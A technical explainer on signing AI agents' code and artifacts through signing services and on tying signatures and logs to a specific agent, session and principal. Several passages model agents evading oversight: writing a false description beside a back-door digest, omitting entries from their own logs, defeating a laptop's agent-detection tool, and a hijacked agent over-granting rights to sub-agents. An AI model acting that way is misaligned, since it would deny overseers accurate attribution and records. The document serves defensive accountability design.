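# Code and Artifact Signing for AI Agents Through Signing Services

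## What a digital signature can prove about an agent's work

A digital signature is a short piece of data that a signer computes from a file and a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Software teams sign source code, packages and updates so that the people who install them can tell where they came from and whether anyone altered them on the way. The signer may be a person, a script that a person wrote or, more recently, an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task for a person or organisation (its principal) by running code and calling tools, with some freedom over the steps. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that half of the organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey used agents to write code or assist developers. In 35% of them, agents worked with the automated pipelines that build, test and release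 software.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the source code and commits the change to the project's version history. It then builds the source into an installable package, publishes the package to a public registry, and calls a deployment tool that puts the new version on the company's servers. A week later the servers are leaking customer data, and someone has to work out which step went wrong and who was responsible.

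### Digests, keys and certificates

Signing usually begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a digest, a short output of fixed length that stands in for the file. The signer also needs a key pair. The private key makes signatures and must stay secret; the public key checks them and can go to anyone. Signing and checking are then two operations:

`s = Sign(private key, digest)`

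`Verify(public key, digest, s) = valid or invalid`

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, approves three digital signature techniques. One of them, EdDSA, takes the whole message as input in its plain form, while the other two take a digest of it. A successful check proves the same thing with all three.

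Suppose a file contains only the word "hello". Its digest under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, begins 2cf24dba. The signer computes s from that digest and sends out the file and s together. If somebody then changes the "h" to a capital "H", a recipient who hashes the altered file gets a digest beginning 185f8db3, and Verify returns invalid because s matches only the original digest. To get an altered file accepted, an attacker would need either a different file with the original digest or a new s for the new digest. Under NIST's standard, an approved hash function must make it computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same output, and the signature algorithms are meant to prevent anyone without the private key from signing a different message. This sensitivity is useful for source code, where a one-character change, such as `<` in place of `<=`, can change when a loop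 stops. However, a failed check does not show which character changed or who changed it.

A valid signature proves that someone able to use the corresponding private key signed these bytes. The signer may be a person, a script, an agent or a thief, and doesn't need to possess the key. Many organisations now rely on a signing service, which holds private keys and returns signatures to authorised callers over an API, so the caller never has the key. The signature also doesn't carry a date that a stranger can rely on. That requires a trusted timestamp, which is a separate signed statement from a time authority.

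A public key alone doesn't identify its owner. As NIST remarks, anybody can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. To link a key to a name, a certificate authority issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a named identity for a stated period. The authority also needs to establish that the applicant has the private key. Otherwise a dishonest applicant could get their own name attached to somebody else's public key and claim that person's messages. NIST uses "verification" for the mathematical check of a signature and "validation" for that check plus these assurances about the owner. Everyday talk of a "verified" signature doesn't make this distinction.

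An automated job can identify itself to a certificate authority with an OpenID Connect (OIDC) token, a short-lived signed statement of identity that other services accept as a login. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider OIDC, among other standards, for a NIST project on agents. Where the private key needs strong protection, an organisation can put it in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses private keys internally and is designed not to release them. Signers can sign statements as well as files. A signed statement about an artifact (any file that a process produces, such as a commit or a package) or about a running system is called an attestation. An attestation that records the source, builder and process behind an artifact is its provenance.

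### Four places to sign in one bug fix

The bug fix offers four points at which somebody could make a signature. At most of them the likely signer is not the agent.

| Step | What carries the signature | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The change to the source code | The developer, a bot account, or the platform that hosts the code |
| Build | The package's provenance | The build job, with a certificate that it obtains using an OIDC token |
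| Publication | A statement that an authorised user published the package | The package registry |
| Deployment call | A receipt, meaning a signed record of one action and its result | The agent's own software, the deployment tool, or a separate component between the two |

GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes three kinds of commit signer. Users sign on their own machines with their own keys, GitHub signs the commits that people make through its web interface, and a bot can sign as itself. A commit labelled "Verified" may therefore have been signed by any of the three. Packages have a clearer separation of roles. *Generating provenance statements*, from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, describes a provenance attestation that links a package to its source and build instructions. The registry generates a separate publish attestation when an authorised user publishes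 the package. For provenance, the build job presents its OIDC token to Sigstore, a public signing service, whose certificate authority issues a certificate containing the build information.

There is less agreement about who should sign the record of the deployment call. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the called service sign, because the code that misbehaves also writes the agent's own trace. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) assigns signing to a separate component, which has its own key and through which every call that needs a credential must pass. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would have each organisation sign for its own agents' actions. It concedes that such a record does not prove the action happened, only that the organisation vouches for the record's accuracy.

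### What the arithmetic leaves out

Even if the company investigating the leak finds all four signatures and they all verify, it cannot conclude that this particular agent requested any of them. Verify takes only the public key, the digest and s, none of which records who made the request. If the agent runs on the developer's laptop and can use the developer's signing key, its commits and the developer's commits both verify against the same public key. *Witnessd* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a person called Alice signs text that a language model may have written. Her signature shows that she has the key and attests to the content, but not whether she wrote it. Evidence of which agent made a request has to come from outside the signature, for instance from an identity check at the time of the request.

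A signature does not prove that the principal wanted the result, as Schneier (2000) argued in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*. He had signed thousands of documents, but his computer had calculated every signature, and a rogue program could display one message and sign another. Moving the key into a secure module would not help, he argued, because the module still depends on the untrusted computer for its input and output. The same argument applies to today's HSMs, because an HSM that receives only a digest cannot tell a bug fix from a back door and will sign either for an authorised caller.

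NIST's standard lists non-repudiation among the benefits of signing, meaning that the signatory cannot easily deny the signature afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes key-holder non-repudiation, which is proof that the holder of a private key produced the signature, from intent non-repudiation, which is proof that a human understood and intended the specific effect. Existing cryptography reliably provides proof about the key-holder, but proof of intent remains an open problem.

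A signature is harder to connect to a person's intent when an agent does the work. Schneier at least picked the menu item and typed the passphrase. The developer in the example asked for a bug fix, and a model then chose the edit, the build and the deployment command by a process that leaves no cryptographic record. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, closing the gap between instruction and action requires either a person's involvement in consequential actions or a formal demonstration that the action falls within the original instruction, rather than more cryptography.

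Human approval also leaves a gap in the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents an invented teaching case in which an agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat interface, although the company's authorisation server holds no permission covering that email. The confirmation establishes only that the interface logged an event under the user's account. Even a proper permission would not show what the user understood when granting it. Similarly, GitHub labels a signed commit only "Partially verified" if its author is not the committer and has switched on a stricter display setting, because the signature does not guarantee the author's consent.

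Signatures also can't prove that the content is correct or safe. If the agent misread the bug and deleted an access check, every signature from commit to deployment would still verify, because each signer would have signed exactly the bytes it received. npm warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, similarly says that provenance makes the links back to the source hard to fake, but users still have to follow those links and judge for themselves. In the leak, provenance would help an investigator trace the package on the server to the commit that removed the check.

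Because signatures authenticate only origin and cannot establish in advance that an action is correct or safe, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching to selected agent actions a compact proof that the action satisfies a formal specification. The approach suits rules that people can write down exactly, such as a spending limit, but a requirement such as "fixes the bug and breaks nothing else" is much harder to specify.

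### Shared accounts and editable logs

Without signatures, the company would have to rely on account names and log files, which are weaker evidence than they look. A service account is a login for a program rather than a person. If the agent, a nightly script and three engineers all use a service account called "build-bot", the deployment tool's log shows only that build-bot made the call, not which of them was using it. Signing alone doesn't fix this, because if build-bot has permission to call the signing service, the signature doesn't show which of them requested it either.

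Such arrangements are common. Baron found that 43% of organisations ran agents under shared or generic service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity, while 36% gave agents a dedicated identity (organisations could report more than one). Borrowing a person's login may be the worse choice. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) notes that every downstream log will then attribute the agent's action to that person.

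It is less certain how badly attribution suffers in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release for Baron's survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), leads with the 68% of organisations that, in Baron's wording, could not "very clearly" tell the two apart. Some of these may still manage it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. Another 2026 survey, cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, found that only 28% could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The answers evidently depend on how demanding the question is, and Aembit, which sponsored Baron's survey, sells identity management for agents. The figures on shared and borrowed accounts are firmer evidence because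 they describe how accounts are set up rather than how confident respondents feel.

Ordinary logs have a different weakness, because whoever controls the file can change it. In the example, an agent or employee with administrator rights on the server could delete the line recording the agent's deployment call. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that builds control software for agents, consider conventional logs adequate for debugging but not for a dispute, because the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays the record. In February 2026 Booth and colleagues asked industry how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to bind those actions to human authorisation. The NIST centre behind the project has since released a summary of the replies, and according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* it is still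 soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper had "AI").

Signing the log helps reveal edits but is less useful for omissions. Logs are commonly signed as a hash chain, where each entry includes a digest of the one before, so anyone with an independent copy of the chain's end point can detect a later change. The chain stays intact, however, if an entry was never written. Zhao cites a 2026 preprint in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

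Zhao's teaching case ends with an example of both weaknesses. The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have been using the agent's account. The signatures in the file can't show which of these happened. Finding out requires another record that shows who sent the email, such as a client identifier at the gateway.

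## How a signing service signs without releasing the key

A program that can read a private key can copy it, and anyone who has the copy can sign on any computer without leaving a record. With a signing service, callers must request each signature, so the service can check their permission and record which login made the request.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agent in the bug fix needs a signature for its package, and the company has already created a signing key in Google Cloud KMS (Key Management Service). Most of the procedure in Google Cloud's *Creating and validating digital signatures* happens on the caller's side. The agent's software hashes the package on its own machine, using a hash function that suits the key. It then logs in to Google Cloud and sends the digest, along with the name and version of the key. For the one-word file "hello", the request would look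 like this, with the path shortened:

```
POST .../cryptoKeys/package-signing/cryptoKeyVersions/3:asymmetricSign

{
  "digest": {
    "sha256": "LPJNul+wow4m6DsqxbninhsWHlwfp0JecwQzYpOLmCQ="
  },
  "digestCrc32c": "..."
}
```

The long string is the digest that began 2cf24dba, written in base64, which represents binary data as text. The request contains neither the file nor its name. The second field is an optional checksum that lets the service detect accidental damage to the digest in transit. It does not protect against an attacker, who could compute a new checksum for an altered digest.

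The service now checks whether the caller's login has the permission `cloudkms.cryptoKeyVersions.useToSign` for this key. If it does, the HSM computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and outputs only the signature. The service logs the call, provided that the company has switched logging on, and sends a response:

```
{
  "signature": "MEUCIQ...",
  "signatureCrc32c": "...",
  "verifiedDigestCrc32c": true,
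  "name": ".../cryptoKeyVersions/3",
  "protectionLevel": "HSM"
}
```

Google Cloud's reference page *Method: cryptoKeyVersions.asymmetricSign* advises callers to compare the returned name with the key they meant to use and to discard the response if a checksum doesn't match.

The agent's signing tool then has to put the signature where recipients will look for it, which may be inside the program file, in the package's metadata or in a separate file next to the package. Recipients can check the signature without contacting Google, using the public key, the file and a program such as OpenSSL, which prints "Verified OK" if the signature is valid.

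The signing service's response contains no date. *Sign*, the documentation for the equivalent call in Amazon's AWS KMS, suggests including a time in the signed message. However, the signer supplies that time, so a thief with signing permission could write any date. To get a trusted timestamp, the caller sends a digest of the finished signature to a timestamp authority and attaches the authority's reply to the package. If the time in the reply is before the certificate's expiry date, recipients can still accept the signature after the certificate expires.

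Callers can get the hashing step wrong. AWS KMS accepts either a digest or a whole message of up to 4,096 bytes, and the caller specifies which in the `MessageType` field. If a caller sends a digest but labels it as a raw message, AWS hashes it again, and the signature may then fail in software that expects a single hash. AWS warns that the opposite mistake, labelling an unhashed message as a digest, can compromise the security of the signing operation. An agent that writes its own signing script could make either mistake, so the script should check each signature against the public key and the original file before publishing.

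### Who holds the key and who checks the customer

AWS KMS and Google Cloud KMS are general key services that sign digests for any purpose. They check the caller's login but don't identify the customer to outsiders. If recipients need to see the company's name, the company has to get a certificate for its public key from a certificate authority. AWS allows a caller in one account to sign with a key in another if it has permission, so the caller and the key's owner can belong to different organisations. HashiCorp Vault's transit engine offers similar signing calls in software that an organisation can run on its own servers. The organisation then holds its own keys, and a caller presents a Vault token whose policy covers the key.

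Managed code-signing services also manage the certificate. In Microsoft's service, Artifact Signing (formerly Trusted Signing), a customer creates an account, an identity validation and a certificate profile, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. The customer can do most of this from the command line but must complete identity validation in the Azure web portal. A Microsoft team assesses the evidence, and a customer who has to supply extra documents gets three attempts before Microsoft ends the process. Microsoft offers publicly trusted certificates to organisations in the USA, Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

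Once Microsoft has approved the customer, the service creates the keys and certificates and replaces them automatically. Microsoft's *What is Trusted Signing?* describes HSMs certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government security standard for cryptographic devices, and a built-in timestamping service. The certificates are short-lived, but a publisher's reputation survives each replacement because Microsoft ties it to the publisher's verified identity. Besides desktop programs, the service can sign container images, which are packaged programs that run on servers (YiZha, 2026, *Simplifying Image Signing with Notary Project and Artifact Signing (GA)*).

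A tutorial by TeamDev, a software company, lists what a calling application needs: its tenant and client IDs, the account name, the subscription ID, the signing endpoint and the name of the certificate profile. The tutorial also gives the application a role for managing identity validation requests. That role isn't needed for signing, so a company whose agents run under the application would be safer leaving it with a person.

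Some certificate authorities also run signing services. DigiCert's *Hash sign a document with Content Signing Service* describes a document-signing service in which the caller presents an API token and the ID of a signing credential, and a person then approves the request in a phone app. The service returns signature activation data, a temporary proof of the approval, which the caller includes in its signing request. By default, DigiCert requires a new approval in its production environment only after one million hashes or 95 days. With these settings, the person is granting standing permission to sign rather than approving a particular document.

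DigiCert's calls follow a common API from the Cloud Signature Consortium, a nonprofit association of companies and academic organisations. Its *Architectures and protocols for remote signature applications* (2025) is aimed particularly at electronic signatures under European Union law. Under this API, each provider holds its customers' keys, typically in an HSM, and works with a certificate authority to link the keys to names. The user may log in with the provider or with the organisation that runs the calling application, such as a bank that already knows its customers.

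The consortium's API separates permission to call the service from permission to use a particular key. A request for the second permission can list the exact digests to sign and the number of signatures. If Alice approves one signature on digest A, the service should refuse an agent that submits digest B or submits A a second time. The stricter of two assurance levels requires this link between approval and document, as well as a second authentication factor. AWS's and Google's signing calls have no equivalent field, so a caller with permission to use a key can have any digest signed.

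Alice can't approve thousands of automated signatures one at a time. For automated signing, the consortium describes electronic seals, which are signatures made with an organisation's certificate. A seal shows where a document came from and that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't necessarily commit the organisation to the content. To avoid involving a person each time, a provider can accept a PIN that software enters, require only the access token, or issue one approval for a large but limited number of signatures. The last option seems best for agents because the person who gives the approval also limits how many signatures a runaway program can make.

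| Service | Who holds the key | Who verifies the customer's identity | What the caller presents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, Google Cloud KMS | The cloud provider | A certificate authority, if the customer wants a certificate | A cloud login with signing permission for the key |
| Vault transit engine | The organisation that runs Vault | A certificate authority, if the customer wants a certificate | A Vault token whose policy covers the key |
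| Microsoft Artifact Signing | Microsoft | Microsoft | An application login with a signing role, the account and the certificate profile |
| Providers using the consortium's API | The provider | The provider or a certificate authority, before issue of the certificate | An access token and an authorisation to use the key |

### The limits of signing a digest

A service that receives only a digest can enforce rules about who signs, with which key and how often, but not about what the file contains. For example, Google's elliptic-curve keys officially take SHA digests, but according to its documentation, a customer can submit a digest from Keccak, a different hash function, under the SHA label if it has the same length. The service signs it because it can't determine from the bytes which function produced them, let alone which file.

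A description of the file doesn't solve this problem if the caller writes it. DigiCert's sample approval request contains the word "Sign" followed by a file name, and the consortium's API allows up to 500 characters of free text. A compromised agent could write "Sign release notes" next to the digest of a back door, and the service couldn't detect the mismatch. In the digest-signing option described in *QES CSC*, the documentation for the Belgian identity app itsme, an outside application is responsible for showing users what they are signing. The approval is then only as reliable as that application. Schneier raised the same objection to signing on an untrusted computer.

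Signing services accept digests because sending a digest is faster and more private than uploading the whole file. Uploading a two-gigabyte container image over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 160 seconds, whereas a SHA-256 digest fits in one small message. Microsoft also advertises that files never leave the customer's environment, which is valuable to a company with unreleased software.

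The consortium's API also supports providers that accept the whole document, which lets the provider compute the digest itself and show the approver the document it is about to sign. A code-signing service built this way could scan each upload for known malware. But the customer has to trust the provider with its files, and the provider has to store large uploads safely and understand every file format it inspects. A scan would still be unlikely to catch the agent's deletion of the access check in the bug fix, because the package contains no malware.

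A service could also refuse to sign a digest unless the request came with signed provenance for the same digest, naming an approved repository and build system. The file could then stay private. This rule would stop the agent from signing a package it had built on the developer's laptop. However, every release, including an urgent repair, would have to go through a build system that produces such provenance, and somebody would have to maintain the list of approved builders. The package with the deleted access check would still pass, since an approved system built it from the company's source code.

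### The rules for publicly trusted code signing

A company that signs software only for its own servers can choose how to store its keys. If it wants other people's computers to recognise the signature, it usually needs a certificate from an authority whose root certificate comes with widely used software, such as an operating system. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for these publicly trusted certificates.

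According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), customers have had to keep their code-signing keys in certified hardware since 1 June 2023. The hardware must meet at least level 2 of FIPS 140-2 or an equivalent international standard. Before that date, a customer with an ordinary certificate could use an uncertified USB token, as long as it stayed apart from the signing computer between sessions. Customers now have three options:

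- They can use their own hardware module.
- They can use a cloud key service that keeps the key inside its HSM, with logging of all access and operations switched on.
- They can use a signing service, which must have hardware certified to level 3 or an equivalent standard and must never hand the key over to the customer.

A USB token works well enough for a developer at a desk, but an agent in a cloud container has nowhere to plug one in. The agent needs a key it can use over a network, which in practice means one of the other two options or an HSM connected to the company's own network. The rules for signing services also suit automation, because they require either multi-factor authentication or server-to-server authentication, and the second allows a program to log in without a person entering a code.

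Certificate authorities must also make sure that the key is in suitable hardware. They can ship a device with the key already on it, check a statement signed with the device manufacturer's certificate, or rely on an audit, among other methods. For a customer of a compliant signing service, an agreement to use that service is enough. This saves the customer some work, though the service has to undergo audits.

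The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, for certificates issued from 1 March 2026. A company that signs releases for ten years will need at least eight certificates, up from four under the old limit. Two Microsoft employees proposed the change. DigiCert's article *Understanding the New Code-Signing Certificate Validity Change* (Coclin, 2025) presents it as part of an effort to encourage automation. Microsoft and DigiCert both sell signing services, so they stand to gain from the change. There is also a security reason for the shorter limit, because a thief with a stolen key has less time before its certificate expires.

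Many programs stay in use for longer than 460 days, which makes timestamps more important. Authorities that issue code-signing certificates must also run a timestamp authority and recommend it to their customers. The timestamp authority must synchronise its clock with an official source of universal time at least every 24 hours.

None of these rules identifies the agent. A code-signing certificate contains the publisher's verified legal name, and the CA/Browser Forum notes that it identifies only the publisher, not a particular piece of software. If three agents and a human engineer each sign a release for the same company, customers see the company's name on all four releases.

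### What the service's log adds

To find out which login requested a signature, the company has to check the signing service's own log. AWS records calls to its key service in a log called CloudTrail. The entry in AWS's *Sign* log example gives the time of the request, the user's name, account and IP address, the ID of the access key used to log in, the signing key and the algorithm. AWS writes the entry itself, so an agent whose only permission is to sign can't omit or edit it.

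The CloudTrail entry for a signing call contains neither the digest nor the signature. In *Can Cloudtrail support KMS code signing transparency logs (e.g. by logging signatures)?*, a question on AWS's help forum, a customer wanted to publish a log proving that a key had never signed unknown code. The accepted answer from AWS explains that CloudTrail omits both on purpose and that customers can't change this. Suppose a company published 40 releases last month and CloudTrail shows 41 successful signing calls. The company knows it can't account for one signature. The extra call may have been a harmless retry after a lost connection, or it may have signed a back door, and the log doesn't show which.

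AWS's answer suggests that the customer either use AWS Signer, a dedicated signing service that keeps its own audit trail, or write a wrapper, a small program that records each request before passing it to the key service. The customer objected that someone misusing the key could log a plausible entry. The objection holds if the agents can also call the key service directly. But if only the wrapper has signing permission and it runs where the agents can't alter it, an agent can't get a signature without leaving the digest in the wrapper's log. The company can then compare the number of entries with CloudTrail. The wrapper still needs protection, because anyone who takes control of it gains its signing permission.

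Google Cloud may not log a signing call at all. Google's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes signing calls as "Data Access" events. *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that logs of these events are off by default for every Google Cloud product except the BigQuery database, because they can become very large. A company that uses the service for a publicly trusted certificate has to turn them on to comply with the CA/Browser Forum's rules. Other companies could discover only after an incident that they have no record of who used the key.

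Even a complete log can't distinguish agents that share a login such as "build-bot". If three of them on one server each request a signature at 14:02, CloudTrail will show three entries with the same user, access key, IP address and signing key. Each entry also has its own request ID, but this helps identify the agent only if its software saved the matching ID from the response. Similarly, when an application logs in to the consortium's API with its own credentials, the login doesn't identify an individual user. BankID's *Overview*, for instance, describes signing credentials that belong to the calling client, so two agents behind the same client would share them.

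Some services let the caller add a note. Google's log has a field for context that the caller provides, and the consortium's API accepts arbitrary data, such as a transaction number, which the provider may log. An agent could put its name or session number there. This would help an engineer trace an ordinary fault, but it is weak evidence in a dispute, because any other program using "build-bot" could enter the same name. If each agent had its own login, the service itself would record which agent's login was used.

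## Linking a signature to an agent, its session and the person it acts for

A signing service identifies its caller only by the credential sent with the request, and information about who is behind that credential is often lost along a chain of calls. Teleport, which sells access-control software, gives the example of agents whose tool calls go through a gateway in AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, to small programs that then call AWS. By default, each program can identify AgentCore as its caller but not the person behind the request. When a program requests a list of storage buckets, AWS can identify the requester only as a role called "lambda-service-role".

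Giving each agent its own login would help, but the company first has to decide what counts as one agent.

### Four meanings of "the same agent"

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a coding agent called Fixer on their laptops. Alice has two conversations open, one about the company's shop and one about its billing system, and Bob has one. Both copies use the same model, the trained network that chooses the steps, and are the same product, the software that surrounds the model and runs its commands. But there are two running instances, one per laptop, and three sessions, because each conversation has its own instructions and history.

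An investigator may need any of these names. If a model version is found to delete access checks too often, the company has to find every commit made with that version, whoever asked for it. If malware has infected Bob's laptop, the company has to cut off his instance but can leave Alice's running. To learn why Fixer removed a check from the shop's code, an engineer needs to find the session, because its history contains Alice's request and the files the model read.

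The record should name the principal, the person the agent acts for, in its own field. Naming only the person wouldn't distinguish their actions from the agent's, and naming only the session would leave nobody to ask once someone had deleted its history. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, separates the human principal, the service account and the agent's session, but it puts the agent instance and the session in one layer. Separate fields for these two would be safer, since one instance can run several sessions and a user may resume a session on another machine.

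Even an exact instance name doesn't show what the agent could do, because agents now acquire tools and direct sub-agents while they run. Zhou argues in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) that no existing security layer can verify an agent's capabilities. An instance that could only edit files at 9:00 may have a deployment tool by 9:30. Errico's fourth layer therefore holds the permissions attached to each identity at the time of the action.

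### Keys for agents and identities from the platform

The most direct way to identify an agent is to give it a key pair and keep a list of which public key belongs to which agent. *ATTP* (2026), an individual's draft proposal for an internet standard, does this for every agent. Any company that trusts the list can check an agent's signature, even if it uses a different cloud platform from the company that runs the agent.

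The agent's private key then needs safe storage. An agent that runs commands can read any file or environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts) that its code can read. *How OIDC workload identity works* (Allam, 2026) explains that when an agent opens a settings file while debugging, the API key in the file enters the model's context, goes to the model provider and ends up in the session's logs. A private key in the same file would end up in the same places. Copying is also a problem, because two instances started from a disk image that contains a key will share an identity.

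A key service can prevent both. HKU SPACE's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* reproduces an AWS design in which an agent asks AgentCore for access to an orders API. AgentCore writes a short-lived login statement, has AWS KMS sign it and sends the result to the company's identity provider. The private key never leaves KMS. But AgentCore still has to identify the agent, so the agent needs some earlier credential.

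Workload identity can supply that first credential. A workload is a running program, such as a build job or a container, and the platform that runs it can confirm its identity without giving it a long-lived secret. The job requests an OIDC token from the platform for use with one service. The platform can already identify the job, so it writes the job's name into the token, signs the token and returns it. The job presents the token to the service, which fetches the platform's public key and checks the signature. The service also checks that the token comes from the expected issuer, is meant for this service, has not expired and names a subject that the service's rules allow. In Allam's example, the token names one branch of one GitHub repository and expires after five minutes.

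GitHub issues tokens for all its customers' jobs, so a company that checks only a token's issuer and intended service would accept a job from any GitHub repository, including one an attacker created minutes earlier.

AWS previewed identity credentials for agents in December 2026. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), says that AWS compares a program's actual environment with an identity template before issuing a credential. The credentials follow SPIFFE, an open standard for naming running software. Tokens last up to one hour and certificates 12 hours by default. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), which relies on coverage of the keynote, reports that every sub-agent will also get an identity. It warns that an agent running under a broad role still has all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called.

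A platform can usually name the container but not the conversation inside it. The other names can go into the OIDC token as extra fields, called claims. A token for one of Alice's sessions might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://signing.example.com",
  "agent_instance": "fixer-laptop-12",
  "agent_session": "s-4471",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

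The issuer's signature covers every claim in the token, so nobody can change the session number afterwards. But if the issuer copied that number from the agent's software, the claim is no more reliable than a note a caller adds to a signing log. This affects anything that later relies on the token, including the short-lived signing certificates that Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues in exchange for such tokens. A co-author line naming an agent in a commit message has the same weakness, because whoever writes the message can type any name.

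### Steele's demonstration on a laptop

Reliable claims are hardest to get on a developer's own computer, where the person and the agent normally use the same login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 1 December 2026) presents a working demonstration meant to let a company's AWS administrators distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop.

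Steele's command-line tool fetches AWS credentials whenever a program on the laptop needs them. It first looks for signs of an agent. Coding agents generally set identifying environment variables when they launch other programs. For example, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and Amp and Codex set variables containing a thread ID. One variable can therefore identify both the product and the session.

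The tool then has to report this to a server, which can't trust the laptop because an agent could tamper with an ordinary tool and make it report that no agent was present. Steele's solution is App Attest, an Apple feature available on Macs since macOS 27. It lets an application produce a cryptographic statement that a server can use to verify that the application is unmodified. The tool also identifies itself to the server with a private key that other applications can't use. The key is kept in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the Mac's hardware.

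The server is an OIDC identity provider that Steele built. It issues a token containing the user's name and the tool's findings, and it signs the token with a key in AWS KMS, so a signing service also protects the evidence about who is calling. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials and carries the claims into CloudTrail through a feature called trusted identity propagation. AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* describes the general idea as passing along information about the requester, which the receiving service uses to authorise access. An earlier version, which AWS (2024) announced, already put the user's ID in the log. The newer one adds whatever the identity provider knows about the agent, as in Steele's sample entry:

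| Field in the log | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | aidan | The person |
| `agent` | amp | The product |
| `agent_session` | An ID beginning T-01a23088 | The session |
| `device_serial` | The Mac's serial number | The laptop |
| `agent_evidence` | env | The basis for the finding, here environment variables |

If an agent deleted a storage bucket, an administrator could trace the log entry to the exact conversation in which it happened. The entry doesn't name the model, so the administrator would have to look for that in the session's history. The entry Steele shows records a harmless call that asks AWS for the caller's identity. Steele doesn't show an entry for a signing request.

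The tool encrypts the AWS credentials it stores on disk, using the role and the result of the agent check as inputs. Credentials that an engineer fetched in person should therefore fail to decrypt when the tool next detects an agent.

Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and says a particularly malicious agent could evade it. App Attest doesn't prevent this, because it verifies the program that makes the report, and an unmodified program will still report "no agent" if it finds no sign of one. A log entry that names an agent is therefore stronger evidence than one that names none. Steele also suggests using the claims in access rules, so that a person can open certain files but an agent can't. Such a rule would prevent accidents by ordinary agents but wouldn't stop the hostile agent he describes. He says his purpose is to improve operations rather than to lock anything down, and adds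 that an AI wrote all the code and that he hasn't reviewed it closely.

Steele mentions extending the tool with Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, for sensitive roles. A fingerprint would give the server positive evidence that a person was present, which is stronger than the absence of environment variables.

### Passing rights from person to agent to sub-agent

Steele's log entry records one person and one agent. If the agent starts sub-agents, the signing service also needs a record of who gave each of them its rights. The simplest method is to pass them Alice's token, but then every sub-agent can do everything Alice can, and the service can't distinguish any of them from her.

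Token exchange avoids this. *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* (2026) describes an agent that trades the user's token for a new one limited to a single service. Cognito, AWS's login service for applications, added the feature in November 2026. If the agent also presents its own token, the new token names the agent in a claim called `act`, according to AiSeek's *Cognito Adds OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange Under RFC 8693* (2026). The service can then identify Fixer as the agent calling for Alice. The new token can have a narrower scope, but somebody has to configure the limits.

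For a longer chain, the service should enforce a general rule that each step may only narrow the rights it received. Suppose Alice asks Fixer to repair the shop, and Fixer starts a sub-agent to package the result:

| | Actions | Projects | Signatures | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own rights | read, write, sign, publish, deploy | shop, billing | no limit | 17:00 |
| Alice's grant to Fixer | read, write, sign | shop | 2 | 12:00 |
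| Fixer's grant to the sub-agent | sign | shop | 1 | 10:15 |

Alice signs her grant, which contains Fixer's public key. Fixer signs the second grant, which contains the sub-agent's public key. The sub-agent signs its request with its own key and sends both grants along. The service checks the three signatures and confirms that each grant names the key that signed the next item in the chain. It then works out what the sub-agent may do:

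`allowed actions = Alice's rights ∩ first grant ∩ second grant`

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both", which here is "sign". At 10:05 the sub-agent can get a signature on the shop's package, but at 10:20 the service refuses, because the earliest expiry time in the chain has passed.

Suppose an attacker takes control of Fixer and makes it grant the sub-agent "sign" and "publish". Fixer's signature on the grant is valid, but Alice's grant doesn't include "publish", so the intersection is still "sign" and the sub-agent can't publish.

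Limits on the number of signatures need more care. If Alice allows two signatures and Fixer starts three sub-agents with one signature each, every sub-agent's grant is narrower than Alice's, but together they permit three signatures. Checking each chain separately would miss this, so the service has to count every signature made under Alice's grant, or under any grant derived from it, against her limit.

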